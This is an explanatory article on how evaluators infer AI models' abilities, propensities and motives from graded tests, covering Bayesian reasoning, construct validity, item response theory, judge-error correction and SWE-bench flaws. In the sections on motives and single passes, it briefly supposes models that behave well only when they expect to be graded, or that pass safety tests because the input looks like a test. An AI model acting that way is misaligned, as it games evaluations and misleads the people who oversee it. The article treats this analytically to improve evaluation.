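# Inferring hidden properties of AI models from graded behaviour when the standard is uncertain or can be gamed

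## What is being inferred when a model is scored?

To evaluate an AI model, researchers give it a set of tasks, record its responses and grade them. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, and regulators and customers rely on the results to judge how useful or dangerous it is. Nearly all of these judgements go beyond the recorded responses. If a company concludes from a high mark on a programming test that a model can program, it is making a claim about work the model has not yet done. Likewise, a regulator who concludes from a clean safety test that a model will not deceive its users is making a claim about conversations that nobody has graded. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when testing people, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

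In such cases, people want to learn about a hidden property, which is a fact about the model that they cannot observe directly. To infer it, they need a standard, which is the rule that determines what counts as a good response. Examples include an answer key, a set of software tests, a rubric or a moral view. The grader is the person, program or other model that applies the standard, and the score is the resulting grade, or the average of many grades.

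### From the property to the claim

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test for AI, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before a human developer fixed it, and has to change the code. It has no access to the software tests used to grade its change. It passes a problem only if all of those tests succeed, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

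Suppose a model passes 60% of the problems and someone concludes that it can program. That person is reasoning backwards along a chain from the score to the ability. The model's ability to program, together with the prompt, the tools and a good deal of chance, produces particular changes to particular files. Software tests mark each change as a pass or a fail. The average of those results supports a claim about programming in general, provided that the 500 problems resemble the programming the reader has in mind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks (standardised tests) for language models, describes the same chain from the test designer's side as a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric and a claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) writes the last step as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement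 M yields the inference I only together with further assumptions A. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions.

A grade is a judgement relative to a standard, whereas the hidden property is a descriptive fact about the model, so a different standard may change the grade even when the model stays the same. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the SWE-bench projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. When shown human-written changes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%, so they were an imperfect standard too. After METR scaled the results to allow for this, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage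 points lower under the maintainers than under the automated tests.

METR does not treat the lower figure as the models' true ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, conditions few human developers work under, and better prompting might remove many of the complaints about style and project conventions. A rejected change could therefore mean that the model cannot write acceptable code, or only that it tends not to unless asked.

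### Ability, propensity and motive

An ability is what a model can do when it tries and is prompted well, while a propensity is how often it tends to do something under given conditions. The two need different tests. To test propensity, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, designed questions so easy that ability should hardly matter. In one illustration, a model must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Since any current model can compare 100 with 101, a wrong answer points to the preference.

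Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also point out that more ability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. If a model can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, an overly cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance. Both miss the best option, the 50% chance, which is worth $15 on average. In experiments on six families of language models, they found that propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and that propensities and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

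A motive is the reason behind a behaviour. Two models might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack during an evaluation, one because of the harm the attack would do and the other because it predicts that graders reward refusals. Their responses and grades would be the same, and the difference would be visible only when the second model did not predict that it would be graded.

The strength of a single piece of evidence therefore depends on the kind of property being inferred. One correct solution to a hard problem is good evidence of an ability, if the model had no access to the answer. One honest answer is weak evidence of a propensity to be honest, because a propensity is a rate. It is even weaker evidence of a motive, since many motives could lead a model to answer honestly when someone is checking.

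### What one pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a grade should move an observer's opinion. Let a model be safe if it would not do serious harm in use, and suppose that before any testing the odds are even. A safe model passes a certain safety test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 20% of the time. The model passes. The probability that it is safe is then

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

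The probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to 83% entirely because safe models pass about five times as often as unsafe ones. A pass is not evidence of safety just because safe models nearly always pass. The size of the rise depends mainly on how often unsafe models pass, which an evaluator can measure directly only on models already known to be unsafe.

Now suppose the unsafe model passes 98% of the time, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar questions or because it behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. The evaluator still sees a single pass. But the probability that the model is safe is now 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98), which is barely above 50%, so the pass provides almost no evidence of safety.

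Statisticians call a hidden property identifiable when different values of it would produce different distributions of data, so that enough data could tell them apart. If safe models pass a test 99% of the time and unsafe models pass 20% of the time, safety is identifiable, and a few independent trials are enough to tell which kind a model is. If the rates are 99% and 98%, safety is still identifiable, but it would take about 158 passes in a row to raise the probability that a model is safe to the 83% that a single pass gave before, and a safe model would pass that many times in a row only about one time in five. If both kinds of model pass 99% of the time, safety is not identifiable from this test, and even a million passes would leave the odds even. Researchers have proved that in some settings no test of behaviour could do better. Identifiability depends on the data, however, and two models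 that a test cannot separate might still differ in their internal workings or in their conduct after release.

### Does the test measure the property?

So far the example has assumed that the test has something to do with safety. Psychologists faced the problem of checking this kind of assumption in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. The usual method was to compare test scores with an accepted criterion, such as checking a multiple-choice spelling test against ordinary dictation. Traits such as anxiety had no satisfactory criterion, so the committee introduced the term "construct validity" for what a test of such a trait needs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach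 and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a "postulated attribute" of people that shows up in their test performance.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but showing that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because academic ambition could produce the same correlation. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. These findings count against ambition as the explanation. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the web of expected relations that gives a construct its meaning.

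Samuel Messick later argued, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself. He named two threats to it. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, as SWE-bench leaves out whether a colleague could maintain the code. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know well. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned this view into a procedure in which the evaluator writes out the claim as an argument, including every inference and assumption between the responses and the conclusion, and judges whether each is plausible.

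Researchers disagree about how much the word "property" commits them to. The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this is too demanding for language models, since nobody has shown that anything inside them corresponds to "reasoning" as a whole, and recommends going back to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. The disagreement may matter less than it seems for abilities and propensities, because one can state both as facts about what the model would do under given conditions. This is harder to do for motives, because attributing a motive to a model is a claim about what produces its behaviour.

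Whichever account is right, mislabelled tests are a practical problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' accuracy rankings on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

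Suppose there is a 30% chance that the safety test measures something irrelevant, in which case safe and unsafe models both pass 90% of the time. Otherwise, safe models pass 99% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, as before. A safe model then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.963, and an unsafe one with probability 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.41. One pass now raises the probability of safety to about 70%, compared with 83% for an evaluator without this doubt.

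### Why a longer test may not help

Asking more questions reduces random error, the luck that varies from one question to the next and tends to cancel out. If a model would pass 60% of all problems like those in a 500-problem test, its score on that test will have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and using four times as many problems would halve it. Many researchers neglect this error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

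Averaging over more questions does not remove an error that they all share. METR found a 24-point gap between software tests and maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Grading more code changes would have reduced the standard error but left the gap roughly the same. Messick calls this kind of variation "excess reliable variance". The variance is reliable because the test produces the same misleading result every time.

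Suppose the test in the safety example is made so long that, if it is relevant, every safe model passes and every unsafe one fails. There is still a 30% chance that it is irrelevant. If it instead measures a trait that nine models in ten have, extra questions only detect that trait more precisely, and the pass rate stays at 90%. A safe model then passes with probability 0.97 and an unsafe one with probability 0.27, so a pass puts the probability of safety at 78%. More questions of the same kind will not raise it. Passing two ordinary tests, each with a separate 30% chance of being irrelevant, would give about 85%.

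Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted the similarity of two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two safety tests that use the same kind of automated judge may therefore share the same errors, which would make them less separate than they appear.

### Where the inference can break

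Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of a bridge, in which each step from score to conclusion is a span, and the conclusion can fail if one span fails, even when the others hold. For a graded AI model, the inference can fail in three places. First, the test's link to the property may be weak, as with BBQ. Second, the standard may be wrong, missing or disputed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, some because the software checks rejected working code and others because they accepted incomplete fixes. Third, the model or its developer may have adapted to the standard. Cronbach and Meehl discussed human versions of this problem in 1955, including coaching that raised pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, and personality scores that changed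 when people were given the instruction "make yourself look good to an employer".

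## How is ability estimated from many graded answers?

If the answer key is right and nobody has gamed the test, the obvious estimate of a model's ability is its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. But accuracy gives every question the same weight, even one on which strong models do no better than weak ones. It also depends on the test's difficulty, since 60% on a hard test indicates more ability than 60% on an easy one. Researchers can instead use item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams, to estimate the test-takers' abilities and the questions' features together from one table of right and wrong answers.

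### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination sets how quickly that chance changes with ability. If a = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a single answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

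Researchers first estimate a and b from the results of many models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did this for six benchmarks using the recorded answers of 102 language models. They then held a and b fixed to estimate a new model's ability. They started from a prior distribution over abilities and found the θ that best explained which questions the model got right and wrong.

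An example without the prior shows how two models with equal accuracy can get different estimates. A test has 20 questions, all of difficulty 0. Ten have a discrimination of 2 and ten have 0.5. Models A and B both answer 12 questions correctly.

| | Correct where a = 2 | Correct where a = 0.5 | Accuracy | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 0.57 |
| Model B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 60% | 0.09 |

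The probability of a model's whole pattern is the product of the probabilities of its 20 answers. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

Σ a·u = Σ a·P(θ),

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side is 8 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 18 for model A and 5 × 2 + 7 × 0.5 = 13.5 for model B. Solving for θ gives the abilities in the table. On a new question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, model A should succeed 76% of the time and model B 55%.

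Difficulty does not appear on the left side of the equation. If all 20 questions had the same discrimination, two models with 12 correct answers would get the same estimate, even if one had solved the 12 hardest questions and the other the 12 easiest. The first model's success on the hardest questions is offset by its failure on the eight easiest. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions, because 12 correct answers out of 20 hard questions imply more ability than 12 out of 20 easy ones.

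Weighting questions by discrimination can undervalue good ones. A question gets a high discrimination if the models that do well on the rest of the test also do well on it, so a question that needs a skill the rest of the test doesn't measure may get a low one even if it is a good question. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions had wrong labels, but here we assume the answer key is right.

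### What the model takes for granted

The scale of θ has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change θ − b, so it doesn't change any predicted probability. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every discrimination by ten doesn't change the predictions either. As Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, researchers therefore have to fix the zero and the unit by convention, for instance by giving a reference group of models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because 0 then means the group's average rather than no ability, a model at 2 is not twice as able as a model at 1.

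The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind, and leading models now score around 165 on it. The research group Epoch AI computes it by applying item response theory to results from many benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group. The AI company Anthropic keeps an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The same profile warns against comparing scores on the two versions directly, because few results connect the internal data to the public data.

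The two-parameter model also assumes local independence, which means that among AI models of the same ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another. Five questions about a single passage would probably break this assumption, since an AI model that misreads the passage may fail all five. The formula would count that one misreading as five independent failures, and the ability estimate would look more precise than it is.

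A similar problem arises when the models are related. The usual standard errors for a and b treat each model as a separate test-taker, and Takayama and Shimizu note that related language models can violate this assumption. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, had results for 4,576 models when it closed to submissions in March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that these models shared only 64 architectures. Asking one model the same question many times does not help, because it reduces the noise in that model's answers without adding a test-taker.

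Finally, each question must have the same difficulty and discrimination for every model, an assumption known as invariance. If it holds, a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every question in the test. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that are hard to reconcile with this. The paper covers 1,348 models tested on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects.

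Some of these differences had little to do with the content of the questions. Two versions of one Mistral model had almost the same score on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but one led by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 points when it was C. Luo and colleagues added two terms to a simpler item response model, one for how well each model's strengths match each question and one for its tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. When they removed the second term from the scores, two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. These are selected cases, but they show that a single θ can hide a large difference between models, part of which may be a habit of choosing certain letters.

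### Choosing the questions for each model

Grading a model's answer adds little information about its ability if the question is far too easy or far too hard, because the result is nearly certain in advance. Fisher information measures how much an answer would add. In the two-parameter model it is a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of success. It is highest when P is 50%. For a question with a discrimination of 2, it peaks at 1 and falls to 0.19 when P is 95%. The standard error of the ability estimate, θ, is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.2 would therefore take 25 questions with P at 50%, or about 130 with P at 95%.

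Hofmann and colleagues built Fluid Benchmarking on this idea, which educational testers already use in computerised exams. After each answer, they re-estimate the model's ability and pick the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. They stop after a fixed number of questions.

Fluid Benchmarking was tested on language models during training, because a model changes a great deal over a training run and no fixed set of questions suits every stage. The experiment covered six benchmarks and six models, each saved at between 61 and 94 points in its training. Validity was measured by how well a model's estimated rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to test the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 ranks, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that also used ten. Against a stronger method with 143 questions, the error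 fell only from 8.7 to 8.6, but a measure of how much scores varied between successive stages of training fell from 17.9 to 5.5.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better rank predictions to item response theory and the steadier scores to adaptive question selection. Neither removes an error that all the questions share, and the validity check would not detect a habit that raises a model's scores on both benchmarks.

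### Abilities behind many benchmarks

Researchers can also start from total scores on many tasks and look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. In a latent factor model, this takes the form

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's scores and f is a shorter list of its abilities, which psychologists call factors. The table L records how strongly each task depends on each factor, and e is a separate error for each task. If a task has an odd answer format, the error term can absorb the effect of the format and keep it out of the ability estimates.

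Kearns reviews two attempts to apply this method to language models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models on 34 tasks. Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor across 591 models. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and it resembles the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Kearns suspects that the factors in both studies largely reflect model size. The factor that explained the most variance in Burnell and colleagues' data correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

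Computer scientists have usually started with a model's size. Scaling laws are formulas that predict performance from a model's parameters, training data or computing power, and for benchmarks the prediction typically follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of size. Ruan and colleagues used summary scores instead of size. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most, to the results of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first combination alone captured about 80% of the variance. Their method predicted performance on new tasks better than size did, but it has no error term, so the quirks of individual benchmarks directly affect the ability estimates.

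Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which each ability depends on the logarithm of an AI model's parameter count, as in a scaling law, and each task has its own error, as in a factor model. Kearns fitted it to the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Before fitting, Kearns corrected each score for guessing and transformed it so that an S-shaped curve, instead of a straight line, related ability to score.

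An ordinary factor model with a straight-line relation found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance shared across tasks. In the structured capabilities model, which combines an S-shaped curve with information about model size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The curve alone gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so it seems to account for most of the change, although Kearns credits the combined model with removing a factor that stood in for size. Adding size improved the two measures that weigh fit against complexity but slightly worsened the others. The three largest factors still varied with size.

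Kearns then tested prediction on each of the 19 tasks by estimating abilities from the other 18, learning from the lowest 80% of scores how the remaining task depended on those abilities, and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for size alone. Structured capabilities predicted better than size alone on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that scores on other tasks contain information that size does not. They did better than Ruan and colleagues' method on only 12 tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the average improvement came from one task, which tested reasoning about sequences of events in time.

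### Is it "reasoning" or "mathematics"?

Researchers have to choose a name for the ability, because these calculations don't provide one. Takayama and Shimizu define ability as performance within a particular benchmark domain and testing procedure, and they warn against reading it as general intelligence or reasoning. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the names came from a cognitive scientist on the team, who had labelled each task with the ability it seemed to need. The factor they called "reasoning" covered both mathematics tests and BBQ, the social bias test on which model rankings resemble those on reasoning tests.

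One way to justify the name given to a score is to test, one by one, the relations in what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. If a score measures mathematical ability, it should rise and fall with scores on other mathematics tests and be less closely related to scores on geography trivia. It should also stay the same when the names in a word problem change, although Kearns cites several studies in which equally trivial changes moved scores a great deal. When such a prediction fails, either the test or the theory of what it measures has to change.

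For language models, the comparison with unrelated tests is the hard part. Kearns notes that if a mathematics test correlated no more with other mathematics tests than with trivia, there would be no reason to treat mathematics as a separate ability. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after adjusting for size. But the correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve recalling facts from a list, and only 0.11 between a task about sports and a puzzle about liars. The ECI depends on these widespread correlations, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* lists the reason for them as an open question.

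Few benchmark designers do much of this work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search and a language model had narrowed 46,114 papers to 522, which 29 experts then read to make the final selection. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Of the benchmarks, 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, a comparison that is the easiest part of a nomological network to check.

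Some researchers doubt that methods built for people suit language models. A psychologist who tests a thousand adults can usually treat them as a sample from a stable population. Kearns argues that language models may not form such a population, because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of models changes much faster than human abilities do. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks by a standard theory of human cognitive abilities, which separates fluid reasoning from knowledge and reading, but could not get an acceptable fit.

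These objections mainly weaken the case for the names given to the abilities. They matter less when item response theory is used to summarise and predict answers, because prediction does not require a model's abilities to be organised like a person's. Predictions may still fail because the values of a and b come from past models, and a new model trained in a different way may not follow the same pattern.

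### Predicting real work

An ability score should help predict how well a model does on tasks outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI has tested this with its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in which people graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the same criteria they would apply to an employee. The score was the share of criteria that the work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Their ECI scores were also close, at 164 and 166 respectively (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

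The next round, in November 2026, covered the two models' successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including these two, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, a gap the ECI would not have predicted, since the two models roughly tie at the top of that index.

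Chance could explain part of the gap. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was about as large, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. The tie on the index is also uncertain. Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model that same month to better estimate its uncertainty (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

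The two models may have different strengths, which a single number averages away. Something similar appeared in the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 when Lee computed the index from software engineering benchmarks alone. An index can summarize many benchmarks fairly and still poorly predict performance on a job that needs some abilities much more than others.

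Real work also doesn't seem to depend on a single ability that a better index could capture. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, but rated Astra poor at software engineering.

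## How do mistakes in the answer key or the judge distort the estimate?

The estimates so far depend on the grades being correct. But an answer key may list the wrong option, a software test may reject working code, and a language model used as a judge may pass a fluent but wrong answer. The effect of such errors is easiest to calculate for a judge, because researchers can compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of answers.

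### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers that it passes. Its specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a model's true accuracy is θ (which stood for ability in the previous section), its expected raw score is

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones, and a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. The judge passes 450 of the 500 correct answers and, by mistake, 150 of the 500 wrong ones. The raw score is 0.60, although the true accuracy is 0.50. Solving the equation for θ recovers the true figure:

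θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models.

With these error rates, a model that got everything wrong would still score 0.30, and a perfect model would score only 0.90. The judge overestimates accuracy for models whose true accuracy is below 0.75 and underestimates it for those above. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points becomes a raw gap of 6. The shrinking factor, q0 + q1 − 1, is the denominator of the correction and is called Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no number of verdicts can identify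 the model's accuracy.

If J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same for every model, its mistakes do not change the models' expected order. Someone who only wants to know which model is better could then use the raw scores.

### The cost of calibration

Researchers have to estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Such samples are usually small, and the uncertainty in the estimates carries over to the corrected score.

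Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the error rates above, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. For all but a few values of the true accuracy, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value. An interval that allowed for both sources of uncertainty contained it about 95% of the time.

The corrected interval is wide, however. If the true accuracy is 0.50 and the 200 calibration answers are half correct and half wrong, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval about 18 points wide, even with unlimited test answers. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 640 calibration answers. About 200 are enough in their example, but the raw score there is 0.30, which for this judge means a true accuracy of zero, and the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero.

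An evaluator who can get 200 human grades could also ignore the judge and have people grade 200 random test answers. At a true accuracy of 0.50, that gives an interval about 14 points wide, so the simpler method is better with this judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth using, and that the requirement is stricter when the model's accuracy is far from 50%.

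Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None of the seven judges tested on its data was good enough to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The Chatbot Arena result depends on treating the votes as correct, but some of the disagreement between judge and voter may be a matter of taste.

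### When the judge's error rates differ between models

The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the test answers as on the calibration answers. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, a difference that biases several rival methods.

Suppose a second model also has a true accuracy of 0.50, but writes in a confident style that makes its mistakes harder to spot. The judge marks only 50% of its wrong answers as wrong, so its raw score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. An evaluator who corrects this score with the old specificity of 0.70 gets (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.67. Although the two models are equally accurate, their raw scores differ by 10 points and their corrected scores by 17. The correction widens the gap because it divides every difference in raw scores by J, even when the judge's errors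 caused the difference.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If an evaluator calibrates the judge on model B and uses the result for model A, the estimate of A's accuracy will be off by

[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J,

where θ is A's true accuracy, Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B, and J is its value for B. In the example, this is (0 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.17.

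Fiedler then looked for the problem in real data, using two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler could check the judge's decisions against MMLU-Pro's answer key. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's.

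| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction using Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction using each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw comparison much worse, and its interval did not reflect the error. Separate corrections removed this overconfidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from each model's accuracy on its own calibration answers and gives the judge less weight when the judge is poor. It found the right winner but overstated the lead. A different judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern. It also passed only 75% of the correct answers from Gemma 3, so bias towards its own family of models is an unlikely explanation.

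Part of the difference may arise because the judge assessed the reasoning, whereas the answer key covered only the final letter. If Gemma often chose the right letter after faulty reasoning, a careful judge would fail those answers, and Fiedler would count those correct verdicts on the reasoning as mistakes. The judge's scores would still be a poor guide to accuracy, but they might be a better guide to the quality of the reasoning.

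A check for unequal error rates can also miss the problem. On mathematics questions, Gemma led the other model by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J between them was not statistically significant. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models. The safest design needs a separate calibration sample for each model, which gives up much of the saving from using an automated judge.

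### Software tests that reject working code

Software tests are graders too. A test that rejects working code lowers sensitivity, and one that accepts a faulty fix lowers specificity. Evaluators rarely measure either rate. For SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems described earlier, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026).

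OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail.
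- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description asked for a fix to a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, and the 59.4% is a share of those. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so flaws in the test could largely explain the slowdown that prompted the audit.

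Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the project it was working on. The model therefore had information about a change made after the version of the code it was given.

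To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the human-written fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

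This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the problems. It is much weaker evidence of how many points they gained as a result, because a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to write it unaided. The clearest gains are on the flawed problems, where skill alone would rarely produce the arbitrary function name a test requires. In terms of the correction, the tests have a higher sensitivity for a model that remembers the original fix than for an equally skilled model that does not. Besides lowering scores, an overly strict test can therefore measure what was in a model's training data rather than how well it programs.

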